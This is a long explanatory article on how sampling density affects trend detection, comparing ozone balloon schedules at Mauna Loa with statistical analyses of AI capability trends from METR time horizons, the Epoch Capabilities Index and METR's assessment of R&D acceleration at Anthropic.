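Launches are expensive, so Chang and colleagues tested three ways to get a more accurate trend without sampling every day.

The cheapest way to reduce the uncertainty of a trend is to account for the weather at the time of each reading. Dry air from the middle latitudes usually brings more ozone to Mauna Loa, and moist tropical air brings less. Adding the dew point (a measure of humidity) to the trend model raised the share of the variation in ozone that the model explained from 54% to 75%. The researchers' preferred model also includes an index of El Niño, the periodic warming of the tropical Pacific. With daily data, this model reduced the uncertainty of the trend by 35% on average, about as much as making the record a third longer would.

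Adjusting for weather also moved the weekday slopes closer together and greatly improved the Tuesday record. But the adjustment can correct for unrepresentative nights only if the weather data come from those same nights. Monthly averages of dew point worked less well, and the monthly El Niño index did not reduce the sampling error.

One risk of this approach is that a trend in the dew point could change the estimated trend in ozone. To check, the researchers first removed the trend from each weather variable, and the ozone trends then agreed better with one another. Chang and colleagues found that the adjustment also lowered the uncertainty by 34% at a nearby balloon station in Hilo. But the Hilo trend still did not closely match the Mauna Loa trend, even when they used only the dates in both records. They suspect that measurement error and changes in ozone within a single day explain the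 difference.

Their second idea was to keep the weekly schedule for most of the year but sample more often in one season. Extra samples in summer or winter could improve the trend estimate, but extra samples in spring or autumn made it worse on average, even though the monthly averages became more accurate. Even daily sampling in those two seasons did not solve the problem.

Chang and colleagues think the most likely reason is that ozone at Mauna Loa peaks in one of these seasons and is lowest in the other, so the additional samples over-represent an extreme part of the year. They compare this to selection bias. An example in their supplement suggests another reason. The Friday record gave nearly the right slope by chance, because its errors in different months offset one another. Replacing the spring months with perfect averages removed some of those errors and left the rest unbalanced,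 so the slope got worse. In the Sunday record, the same correction made the slope much too high.

Chance may also explain some of the failure. If errors in different months are independent, perfect data for a quarter of the year would reduce the typical error in the slope by only about 13%. With only seven weekday records to compare, chance could easily make a gain that small look like a loss. The experiment therefore shows that seasonal sampling is unreliable at Mauna Loa, but it is weaker evidence that spring and autumn sampling is harmful in general.

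The most successful schedule added samples only after an unusual reading. The researchers used data from the 1980s to calculate the normal ozone level for each month and its standard deviation. From 1990 onwards, they took one reading a week. If it was too far from normal, they took another two days later and, under some versions of the rule, a third two days after that. The extra readings reduce the effect of an unusual one on the monthly average.

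| Rule for extra samples | Average samples a week | Regular schedule with similar trend accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Up to one extra, if the reading is over 0.5 standard deviations from normal | 1.8 | 2 a week |
| Up to two extra, if it is over 1 standard deviation from normal | 2.2 | 3 a week |
| Up to two extra, if it is over 0.5 standard deviations from normal | 2.5 | 5 a week |

The second rule would save a station 41 launches, or about $60,000, a year compared with launching three times a week. The third rule reduced the average error in the slope to about 5%, with half as many launches as the matching regular schedule.

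These savings apply only to the accuracy of the slope. The monthly averages and the uncertainty of the trend were no better than with two or three regular samples a week. A station also needs a reliable baseline before it can use the rule, and Mauna Loa's came from ten years of nearly daily data. The researchers compared several rules on the same 32 years of data, so the best one may look better there than it would at another station.

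A referee for the paper by Chang and colleagues praised the study but pointed out that factors other than statistics control many observing systems. The referee wondered how much the findings would change the frequency of balloon launches, and hoped that nobody would use them to justify fewer launches.

### How the minimum depends on the trend

Ozone researchers do not claim that three samples a week is a universal minimum. Chang and colleagues state that statistical power depends heavily on the size of the trend and on the noise, and that weaker trends need more frequent sampling. Ozone above western Europe was rising by about 1 to 2 ppbv a decade through most of the troposphere, and faster near the top, so detecting the trend took fewer samples than at Mauna Loa. The European thresholds also assume at least 20 years of data with fairly steady variation, and Chang and colleagues describe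 them as minimum requirements.

The sampling rate needed can depend heavily on the quantity being measured. When the researchers thinned Mauna Loa's temperature record to one night a week, the trend and its uncertainty hardly changed. The place and schedule were the same as for ozone, but temperature there varies much less from night to night.

Kreher and colleagues found something similar much higher in the atmosphere. They used a reconstruction of past temperatures at 87 locations to estimate how long it would take to detect the trends that climate models project for this century, with schedules ranging from four readings a day to one a month. Sampling frequency affected the detection time only when readings were four or more days apart. In the upper stratosphere over the tropics, even one reading a month would be enough to detect the trend within 30 years.

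Over the Arctic, at the same height, no schedule would detect the trend in that time, even with four almost perfect readings a day. Lower in the stratosphere, at a site 5 degrees from the North Pole, detection would probably take more than a century. The projected trend there is less than half as large as at a site at 25 degrees north, where detection should take 30 years or less. At these Arctic sites, natural variation between years is too large relative to the trend, and more readings within each month cannot average it away.

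## The case that steep trends show through sparse records

People who trust steep trends think ozone is a poor guide to AI, because the ozone trend at Mauna Loa was very small compared with the noise in a single reading. The time horizons of AI systems have grown more than a hundredfold in three years, while a typical measurement is uncertain by only about a factor of two.

### From task successes to a trend line

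*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) explains how METR calculates a time horizon. METR used 170 tasks that take people between one second and 30 hours, and based most of these times on professionals' successful attempts. Each AI system tried each task about eight times, and METR counted each run as a success or a failure.

METR fits a curve to these results, in which the probability of success falls as tasks get longer:

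P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β (log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here t is the length of the task, h is the system's time horizon, and β describes how quickly success falls. METR chooses the h and β that best match the system's results. When t equals h, the formula gives 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon.

For example, a system with a 60-minute horizon and a β of 0.6 would succeed on about 65% of half-hour tasks and 35% of two-hour tasks. It would reach 80% only on tasks of about 12 minutes. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons are usually four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, but that both double at nearly the same rate.

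METR then fits a least-squares line to the logarithms of the horizons by release date. With base-2 logarithms, the slope is in doublings per year. Kwa and colleagues fitted the line to 12 leading systems released from 2019 to 2025. The first, GPT-2, had a horizon of 2 seconds, and the last, OpenAI's o3, had a horizon of 110 minutes. The horizon doubled every 207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days.

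They obtained the interval by redrawing the tasks and runs at random 10,000 times while keeping the same systems, so it reflects noise from the tasks and runs but not the scatter of individual systems around the trend. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on the economics of coding agents, instead redraws the systems and ignores the uncertainty in METR's tasks. A complete interval would include both sources of uncertainty and be somewhat wider than either of these.

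### A rise much larger than the error bars

In a January 2026 note, METR put the usual error in a time horizon at about a factor of two in each direction, and more for recent systems. The table uses rounded figures from *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026). It also includes Claude Mythos Preview, which reached the upper edge of METR's range, according to *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* (Faster, Please!).

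| System | Release | 50% time horizon | Doublings since GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes | 0 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes | 3.3 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours | 5.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 7.5 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Spring 2026 | At least 16 hours | At least 7.9 |

The measured horizon rose by nearly eight doublings, and an error of a factor of two at either end would change that by only one. If both ends were wrong by that much in the direction that flattens the trend, GPT-4's true horizon would be 8 minutes and Mythos's would be 8 hours. The horizon would still have grown 60-fold in about three years, doubling roughly every six months.

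Even a very wide error bar on a model's time horizon has a limited effect on the estimated doubling time. METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours. If GPT-4's figure is exact, the horizon has doubled every 5.6 months at the lower value and every 3.5 months at the upper one. The horizon is uncertain by a factor of 13, but the doubling time is uncertain by a factor of only 1.6, because the error is spread over all the doublings since GPT-4.

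Errors that all the systems share, such as those from an unusually hard set of tasks, barely affect the slope. Kwa and colleagues are therefore more confident in the slope than in any one system's horizon.

Mistakes in timing the human work matter little for a similar reason. METR's task lengths span a factor of about 10,000, or just over 13 doublings. If METR overestimated the length of its longest tasks by a factor of two relative to its shortest, the measured growth across the whole range would be wrong by one doubling in 13. However, most of the longer tasks have no human timings, and METR acknowledges in its note that a systematic error in their lengths could distort the apparent speed-up in 2025.

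The rise has also held up when people changed the tasks or the method. When METR re-estimated the horizons on its enlarged set of tasks, the new estimates generally fell within the old confidence intervals. Nguyen and Fithian propose a different way to calculate the horizons but do not challenge the exponential growth.

But these results come from software and research tasks. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the method to other kinds of work and found that horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter. A steep trend in one kind of task may be easy to detect but a poor guide to other kinds.

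### Fifteen releases over three years

Suppose an evaluator tests 15 evenly spaced releases over three years, while the true horizon doubles three times a year. Suppose also that the measured horizons scatter around the trend line with a standard deviation of one doubling. This is cautious, because if a factor of two each way is a 95% interval, item noise has a standard deviation of only about half a doubling, which leaves plenty of room for release scatter.

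The squared distances of the release dates from their average add up to 12.9, so the standard error of the slope is 1/√12.9, or about 0.28 doublings a year. The true slope of 3 is nearly 11 standard errors from zero, and 2.8 would be enough for 80% power. A typical 95% interval for the slope runs from 2.45 to 3.55 doublings a year, or a doubling time of about 3.4 to 4.9 months.

| Releases over three years | Standard error (doublings a year) | Doubling time, noise known | Doubling time, noise estimated from the points |
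|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.42 | 3.1 to 5.5 months | 2.8 to 7.2 months |
| 8 | 0.36 | 3.2 to 5.2 months | 3.1 to 5.7 months |
| 15 | 0.28 | 3.4 to 4.9 months | 3.3 to 5.0 months |
| 30 | 0.20 | 3.5 to 4.6 months | 3.5 to 4.6 months |

Five releases would be enough to show that the horizon is rising, but would give only a rough estimate of the rate. Going from 15 releases to 30 narrows the interval by only about half a month.

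Autocorrelation would not hide the trend either. If neighbouring releases had a correlation of 0.5, the standard error would rise to about 0.48. The slope would still be six standard errors from zero, with a doubling time between about 3.0 and 5.8 months.

One bad measurement would not change the slope much. Getting the first release's horizon wrong by a whole doubling would change it by only 0.12 doublings a year, and no other release has more leverage. In its note, METR makes the same point about GPT-2, whose horizon could be 0.5 seconds or 3 seconds without much effect on the trend.

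Relative to the noise in a single observation, the trend in this example is more than 300 times as steep as the ozone trend at Mauna Loa. The average error in the slope would be about 7%, not far from the 5% that Chang and colleagues required for ozone above Europe. The ozone results therefore do not contradict the case for trusting steep trends.

### A second measure of the same rise

The time horizon is one organisation's measure, based on one collection of tasks. Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, publishes another measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It combines scores from many *benchmarks*, the standard tests for comparing AI systems. A single benchmark can track progress for only a short period, because early systems score near zero and later ones near 100%.

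Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method behind the index. They give each system a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α, and choose the values that best fit the formula

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α (C − D)))

This method resembles an item-response model, which estimates each system's ability and each item's difficulty together, but it uses whole benchmarks instead of single items. No system has to take every test, as long as enough systems have taken overlapping ones. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 systems on 38 benchmarks. As with METR's horizons, the calculation doesn't use release dates.

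In Epoch AI's data, GPT-4 scores 126, with a 90% interval of 121 to 130. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, scores 162, with an interval of 159 to 166. The top of GPT-4's interval is 29 points below the bottom of Claude Fable 5's.

The index also tracks METR's time horizon closely. In a straight-line fit, Ho and colleagues' capability scores explained 85% of the variation in its logarithm. They estimated progress at 0.55 units a year on their original scale. When they left out random sets of benchmarks, the estimate stayed between 0.43 and 0.64 in 95% of cases.

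The agreement makes it unlikely that the steep rise comes from METR's choice of tasks. It is weaker evidence about release scatter, because both measures follow many of the same systems and would both rise if developers happened to release several unusually good ones in a row.

### Whether a change of pace also shows

Detecting when progress speeds up, which some analysts say is also possible with sparse records, takes much more data than detecting a trend, because the evaluator has to estimate a separate slope for each part of the record. With 15 releases over three years, the difference between the slopes of the two halves has a standard error of about 1.1 doublings a year, four times that of the overall slope. The pace would have to rise from three doublings a year to about six for the evaluator to have an 80% chance of detecting the change, even if they knew in advance when it happened.

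Kwa and colleagues found that o3 was significantly above their long-run trend (p = 0.006), which suggested that growth had sped up since 2024. But they had only seven leading systems from 2024 and 2025, and said they had low confidence in a separate trend for those years.

Epoch AI had more systems to work with. In an early analysis, it estimated that the best ECI score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and 15 points a year afterwards. It also found that METR's time horizons grew 40% faster from October 2024.

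A curve that can bend will usually fit past data better than a straight line, even if the bend is only noise. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) therefore compared how well different curves predicted results that they had not been fitted to. The study used four measures:

- the ECI;
- the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon;
- an index that Epoch built from several mathematics benchmarks;
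- an index built from WeirdML V2, a benchmark in which systems get five attempts to submit working code, with no external tools.

For each measure, Epoch fitted eight curves. The simplest was a straight line. Another used one line for *reasoning models*, which work through a problem at length before answering, and a separate line for other models. A third was a line that could bend once, at a date estimated from the data. The other five steepened continuously: a line with a slight logarithmic bend, a quadratic, a power law, an exponential, and a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a finite date.

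Epoch also prepared the data in four ways, to check that the answer did not depend on which releases it counted.

| Preparation | What counts as an observation |
|---|---|
| Record on release | Each release that scored higher than every earlier one |
| Named releases | Main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whether or not they set a record |
| Daily maximum | The best score so far, on every day |
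| Daily interpolated | A straight line between one record and the next, read off on every day |

The test used an *expanding window*. Epoch fitted each curve to the earliest part of the record, with at least four or five points, and measured how far its predictions were from the later results. It then added one observation, fitted the curve again, and so on to the end of the record. Epoch decided beforehand to rank the curves mainly by their errors over the six months after each fit. To test how stable the ranking was, it checked whether removing single releases, or blocks containing 10% of the days, changed which curve came out best.

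### Why Epoch interpolates between releases

Developers now release record-setting systems much more often than they used to. After GPT-4 came out in March 2023, nearly a year passed before another system beat its ECI score. Between September 2024 and June 2026, a reasoning model set a new record about every eight weeks.

More frequent releases can look like faster progress. Suppose developers improve their best systems by one point a month, but release one every six months in the first year and every month in the second. In the first year, the latest release is three months old on average, so the daily maximum is 3 points behind the developers' best system. In the second year, it is only half a point behind. Its yearly average therefore rises by 14.5 points instead of 12, and progress seems about 20% faster than it was.

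Interpolating in a straight line between releases removes this error, because every release in this example is on the true line. It also stops periods with many releases from counting for more than periods with few, as they would if Epoch averaged the prediction errors over releases. For the same reason, Epoch interpolated when it measured some of the errors for the two release-based preparations.

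Interpolation adds no new evidence, however. A year between two releases gives 365 daily values but only two measurements. Each interpolated value also depends on the later release, so a forecast from a date between the two may already contain some information about the result it is supposed to predict. Still, Epoch's broad conclusions were the same with all four preparations, which is a reason to trust the finding more.

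### What Epoch found

Three of the four measures sped up relative to a straight line fitted from 2023 onwards. Across these three, fitting separate lines to reasoning models and other models gave the best predictions. Reasoning models started higher and then improved about two to three times as fast. In Epoch's data up to September 2026, the best ECI score has risen by 14 points a year among reasoning models and by 6 among other models.

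WeirdML V2 showed no speed-up, and a single straight line predicted its results best. Epoch suggests that developers have not trained their systems for such a restricted setting. It also notes that the benchmark has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so the test had little power to detect a break. The result is weak evidence that progress on these tasks stayed steady.

The three positive results are not fully independent, because many of the same systems appear in all of them and the mathematics benchmarks also contribute to the ECI. They are still fairly strong evidence of a speed-up. Besides the shape of a few points, Epoch knew which systems were reasoning models, and the split between these and other models coincided with changes in how developers trained and ran their systems.

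Even so, several of the steepening curves predicted nearly as well on individual measures, and Epoch could not settle on a precise growth rate. It also warned that all three measures consist mainly of programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and developers can train systems on the results. Newsroom America's account of METR's November 2026 update gives some support to this warning. AI systems designed new evaluations for METR's staff, who did not consider any of them useful.

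### How quickly an alarm would go off

Ho and colleagues used simulations to test how soon their method would detect an acceleration. They created artificial systems whose capability grew steadily and then suddenly grew faster, and gave each system scores on a random quarter of the benchmarks. They then estimated capabilities from the scores alone, fitted a line with one bend to the best systems, and reported an acceleration if the line was sufficiently steeper after the bend than before it.

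The method detected a doubling of the pace within two to three months when noise was moderate and every system sped up. Noise affected this delay most. Raising the noise from half to four times the baseline level made detection take about four times as long on average. Detection was 27% faster when all systems accelerated than when only a quarter did. The size of the acceleration made little difference.

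These simulated records were much denser than METR's. One typical setting had 600 systems over ten years, or 60 a year, while METR's chart has 26 systems in total. The quick detection also came with many false alarms. When the simulated pace never changed, the method reported an acceleration 38% of the time on average, compared with the usual standard of 5%. The rate ranged from 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the period observed.

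If progress accelerated in 20 out of 100 periods and the method caught every case, it would also raise about 30 false alarms in the other 80, so only two in five alarms would be real. Ho and colleagues recommend using the method to flag possible accelerations for further investigation, alongside other evidence.

They also ran the method on the real record, where it placed a bend in April 2024, after which capability grew 1.95 times as fast as before. This was just below their threshold of 2 for reporting an acceleration, so the method missed a change that Epoch's later study supports.

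## The case that sparse records leave shape and recent pace open

The rise in time horizons is easy to see because analysts can compare systems released years apart. Estimates of the current pace rely mainly on the past year's releases, and even a steep trend has little time to stand out from the noise in one year. Analysts who stress this limit argue that the same few points fit growth that is steady, accelerating or starting to level off, and that these patterns lead to very different forecasts.

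### One year of releases

Suppose an evaluator tests five evenly spaced releases over one year. As in the three-year example, the true horizon doubles three times a year, and the measured horizons scatter around the trend line with a standard deviation of one doubling. The squared distances of the dates from their average add up to 0.625, so the standard error of the slope is 1/√0.625, or about 1.3 doublings a year. With 15 releases over three years, the standard error was 0.28.

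If the evaluator knows the noise in advance, a typical 95% interval runs from 0.5 to 5.5 doublings a year, or a doubling time between 2 months and nearly 2 years. If they have to estimate the noise from the five points, the interval extends 3.18 standard errors on each side of the estimate instead of 1.96, and runs from about −1 to 7 doublings a year. That range includes zero growth, although the true horizon grew eightfold during the year. The evaluator would detect the rise in fewer than four out of ten such years.

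With half as much scatter, the interval would run from about 1 to 5 doublings a year. The evaluator could then report growth, but could not tell whether the horizon was doubling once a year or every ten weeks.

Older releases make the estimate of the recent pace more precise only if the pace has stayed the same, and the evaluator is trying to find out whether it has. Suppose they compare the latest five releases with ten from the previous two years. If growth had stopped completely at the start of the third year, they would detect the change only about six times out of ten, even if they knew how large the noise was and when the change happened.

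A gradual change of pace is also hard to detect. If an evaluator has 15 releases over three years and fits a curve that allows the pace to change, the 95% interval for the change from start to end extends about 4 doublings a year in either direction. So when the true pace is a constant 3 doublings a year, the record will often be compatible with all the histories in this table.

| Pace at the start (doublings a year) | Pace at the end | Total growth over three years | Growth in the fourth year, if the pace keeps changing at the same rate |
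|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 9 doublings | 8-fold |
| 1 | 5 | 9 doublings | About 50-fold |
| 5 | 1 | 9 doublings | About 1.3-fold |

### Four curves through METR's data

The same problem appears in METR's real data. Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, reanalysed the Time Horizon 1.1 results up to OpenAI's GPT-5.2 (December 2025). He used an item-response model to estimate the horizons and their trend together, whereas METR calculates the horizons first and then fits a line to them. In his model, longer tasks are harder on average, but tasks of the same length can differ in difficulty, and systems released on the same day can differ in ability.

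Moss then tried four shapes for the growth of ability over time. A straight line corresponds to exponential growth in the time horizon. A quadratic curve speeds up, a power law can speed up or slow down, and an S-curve eventually levels off. All four fitted the data about equally well, including on results he left out of the fit.

Their forecasts differ much more. The table gives each model's average forecast and 95% probability range for when the 50% horizon will reach two distant levels. Moss connects the 125-year level with forecasts by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, of when AI will automate coding.

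| Shape | One month | 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) |
| S-curve | Almost never | Almost never |

With the straight line, the horizon doubles every 4.3 months (range 3.7 to 5.1). That range is quite narrow, but it depends on the straight line being correct. Moss also warns that all his ranges are too narrow, because he treats the human time for each task as exactly known. When he tried a curve that reaches infinity on a finite date, the data hardly changed the date he had first assumed.

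METR staff replied in the comments that their data go back to GPT-2 in 2019, and that some of Moss's curves would probably fit the earlier years badly. They guessed that a straight line and a power law that speeds up slightly would fit the whole period best. Moss refitted all four shapes to the combined data and found that they still fitted about equally well, but the older systems add a visible kink that no single smooth curve fits well.

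The kink makes the older data less useful for choosing a curve. If developers' methods changed in 2024, growth before then is weak evidence about growth afterwards. Moss wanted to try a line with a break around the release of o1, one of the first reasoning models, but did not fit one. Epoch AI's best predictions came from treating reasoning models separately, so Moss's four shapes may have left out the most plausible one, though his result still holds for the curves he compared.

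### A dispute about the 80% horizon

Moss also claimed that METR's 80% horizons are about ten times too long. He distinguished a *typical* horizon, which assumes a task of average difficulty for its length, from a *marginal* one, which averages over all tasks of that length. Very hard tasks lower the average success rate more than very easy ones raise it, so the marginal 80% horizon is much shorter. Moss thought METR was reporting something like the typical horizon.

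METR staff disagreed. They fit their curve to the results of every task at each length, hard and easy, which brings it closer to the marginal version. For a system they took to be Claude Opus 4.5, METR's 80% horizon was 42 minutes, while Moss's model gave about 110 minutes for the typical horizon and 5 for the marginal one. Moss withdrew his description of METR's method but still doubted that the method gives a marginal horizon.

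A statistician who does some work with METR agreed that the marginal version is the right one, but his own model gave 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's for the best recent systems. He suspected that Moss's figures were so low because many task lengths are only estimates. A task with a wrongly estimated length looks unusually hard or easy for that length, and Moss's model counts the error as real variation in difficulty. He recalled that only about 5 of the 30 longest tasks had times from people who had completed them.

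The choice of definition affects the estimated horizons more than their rate of growth. Moss found that switching from the typical to the marginal definition delays his forecasts by only about one to two years, because it lowers every system's horizon by a similar factor and leaves the slope much the same.

### Whether every doubling means the same

On METR's chart, each doubling of the horizon takes up the same vertical distance, so readers naturally treat a step from 3 to 30 minutes as equal to one from 30 minutes to 5 hours. METR's formula assumes that difficulty for AI rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time. To test whether both steps require the same improvement, Nguyen and Fithian replaced the line with a flexible curve fitted to the data.

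The curve is close to straight over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Tasks that take people 30 minutes are barely harder for AI systems than tasks that take 2, so the step from 3 to 30 minutes is by far the easier of the two steps. The new curve also predicted results on held-out task families better than the straight line did. Most of the improvement came from systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and for some of these the new horizon estimate fell outside METR's 95% interval.

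Suppose the ability of AI systems rises steadily. When they reach the flat stretch, a small gain in ability carries them from 2-minute tasks to half-hour tasks, so the true horizon jumps. Once longer tasks become harder again, the horizon grows more slowly. An analyst could conclude that progress sped up and then slowed down, although ability rose at the same pace throughout.

METR's published horizons mostly avoid such a leap, because its method smooths over the flat stretch. Nguyen and Fithian found that METR's chart is almost identical to a chart of their own ability estimates, rescaled to match (R² = 0.996). They don't dispute the exponential rise, and this result gives some support for treating METR's trend line as a record of ability. But if the line records ability, its labels in minutes and hours are less reliable than the line itself. Nobody knows how difficulty changes for tasks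 much longer than a day, where another flat stretch could make the horizon leap and a steep one could make it appear to plateau.

They also checked how often repeated runs of a task agree. If runs were independent, each succeeding with the probability that METR's curve gives for a task of that length, about 60% of the sets of repeated runs would be all successes or all failures. The actual figure was 83%, so repeated runs add less new information than the formula implies. METR's published intervals allow for much of this, because METR resamples whole task families and tasks as well as runs.

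### Three doubling times from one chart

An analyst who fits a straight line still must choose where it starts. In its January 2026 update, METR gave doubling times for three periods, all ending with the same systems. The last column applies each pace to a system with a 12-hour horizon, roughly METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6.

| Start of the period | Doubling time | Growth in a year | Horizon a year later, from 12 hours |
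|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | About 197 days | 3.6-fold | 43 hours |
| 2023 | 131 days | 7-fold | 83 hours |
| 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold | 206 hours |

If growth had been steady since 2019, the three doubling times would differ only by chance. The large differences among them are evidence that growth sped up, in line with Epoch AI's findings. But people most want to know the recent pace, and that estimate is the least precise of the three because the most recent period has the fewest systems and the shortest span.

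*METR Time Horizons*, an essay on the updated figures, puts the current pace between the two faster rates, at about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. It nevertheless forecasts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027. It argues that developers had been rapidly increasing their spending on reinforcement learning, which trains a system on the results of its own attempts, and could not keep doing so at the same rate once it made up a large share of their computing budget. The forecast depends on this argument about what drives progress, and the time horizons measured so far cannot confirm it.

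### Measurements near the edge of the task set

The latest points on METR's chart have the most influence on estimates of the recent pace, and they are also the hardest to measure. METR's set has only about 230 tasks, ranging from one second to more than 20 hours, and none takes longer than 30 hours. It has plenty of tasks both shorter and longer than half an hour but few longer than 12 hours, so the estimate for a system with a 12-hour horizon depends heavily on the curve the analyst assumes.

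In a research note for METR, *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), Alexander Barry recalculated Claude Opus 4.6's 50% time horizon as if it had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. This change made the model's record strictly better, but its horizon fell from 12 hours to 9.

The standard curve predicts almost certain success on very easy tasks. When a system fails a few of them, the best fit is a shallower curve, which falls to 50% at a longer task length. Removing those failures makes the curve steeper, so it crosses 50% at a shorter task length. Results from more tasks above 12 hours would limit how far the crossing point could move.

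Barry also tried other choices that an analyst could reasonably make. Most of them lowered the horizons of recent systems.

| Change to the analysis | Effect on 50% horizons |
|---|---|
| Use a different success curve | Up to 35% lower for recent systems |
| Leave out tasks that are publicly available | 40% lower for Claude Opus 4.6, usually within 10% for others |
| Count every task above 8 hours as 8 hours | 10–15% lower for recent systems |
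| Try to correct for errors in task lengths | About 25–40% lower for Claude Opus 4.6, with great uncertainty |

Task lengths need correcting because the times are very noisy. Barry estimates that 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and that 80% of researchers' estimates fall within a factor of four. A task is more likely to end up among the longest if someone overestimated its length. METR's figures therefore probably overstate the length of the longest tasks, on average, which makes the best systems look more capable than they are.

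METR also found a mistake in its own method. Until March 2026, its calculation included a term that made every success curve slightly too shallow. Correcting the mistake lowered the 50% horizons of recent systems by up to 20% and had less effect on older ones.

None of these changes overturns the long-run trend. Nearly all the new estimates stay within METR's wide intervals, and Barry thinks the largest source of uncertainty is the choice of tasks, which those intervals already reflect. The changes matter more for the recent pace because they lower the latest estimates and barely move the earlier ones. Lowering the last horizon by 40% would lengthen the doubling time from 4 months to just over 4 in the example with 15 releases over three years, and to 5 months in the example with five releases in one year.

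Once systems can do almost every task in the set, the chart shows little about further progress. If a much stronger system had followed Claude Mythos a month later, METR might again have been able to say only that its horizon was at least 16 hours. The chart would then have levelled off even if progress had continued.

### Measuring the recent pace inside one company

Testing a developer's unreleased systems is one way to learn more about the recent pace. METR did this at Anthropic, where it worked with internal data from 12 August to 29 October 2026. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, examines whether Anthropic's models are improving faster than before and how much AI contributes to that. The evidence included benchmark scores for released and unreleased models, data on training compute and staffing, employee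 surveys, and about 15 interviews.

METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3, according to a summary by Globaia. The most direct evidence came from Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which scores rose by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 points a year afterwards. The later rate is 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

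That interval doesn't cover the choice of method or models. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks. It falls to 1.4 when METR adds models from other companies. METR considered two explanations. Anthropic may have been behind its competitors in 2025 and since caught up, in which case 1.4 may be closer to the general pace of progress. Or the other companies may have tuned their earlier models more closely to these benchmarks, which would have inflated those models' scores and made 1.4 too low.

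Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's warning that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, in which case using that period as a baseline would exaggerate the later speed-up. The index also covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may overstate how much models have improved at other work.

METR's estimate was higher than the figure of 1.7 that Anthropic had published with its Haiku 5.5 model, mainly because METR included newer, unreleased models. Three of them finished training between July and October 2026, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi argues that without such internal models, an analyst could have claimed that capability jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise grew at its old pace. The extra points make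 that explanation much harder to defend. But because they come at the end of the record, where each point has the most leverage, the estimate also depends heavily on measuring these few models correctly.

METR's conclusions about the cause involve more judgement. It was confident that the speed-up did not come from Anthropic increasing its training compute faster than before. It tentatively estimated that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the speed-up in October 2026, with other factors probably playing a large part in late 2025. In informal polls, employees estimated that the latest internal model made them about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, because employees put little effort into them and because faster individual work does not speed up a whole company by the same factor.

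Outsiders can check little of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and METR notes that much of it had several plausible interpretations. METR's staff also disagreed among themselves on some points, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check but said the redacted details could help other developers go faster. In his full statement, in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he agrees that AI is speeding up Anthropic's research but says it is hard to tell exactly how much.

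### When the shape matters

An analyst can detect a trend without knowing its shape, as people who trust steep trends can point out. All four of Moss's curves rise over the period that METR measured, so an analyst who chose the wrong one would still correctly report that systems had become much more capable.

The reply also works fairly well for near-term forecasts. Moss's straight line, power law and quadratic reach a one-month horizon within ten months of one another, on average. For a 125-year horizon, the gap grows to more than two and a half years. Someone preparing for the next couple of releases can therefore use almost any curve that fits, provided they allow for a wide margin of error.

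Knowing a trend's direction is less useful when a decision depends on its current pace. Suppose an evaluator wants to retest a developer's best system before its time horizon has doubled twice. At METR's long-run rate, they can wait 13 months, but at the rate since 2024 they have less than 6. Knowing that the horizon is rising doesn't help them choose between these schedules.

Developers' safety policies can raise the same difficulty. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. After reading the November assessment, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, said in a comment quoted by thezvi that Anthropic seemed to have already crossed the threshold for "dramatic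 acceleration" in its safety policy.

The speed-up at Anthropic may have been a single increase to a new, steady pace or the start of a loop in which better AI systems keep speeding up research. Globaia reports that both fit METR's findings. A steady pace would produce roughly two years of progress at the old rate in 2027, while the AI Futures Project's model gives four to five years, and possibly far more, if there is a loop.

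## Repeated tests of one deployed system

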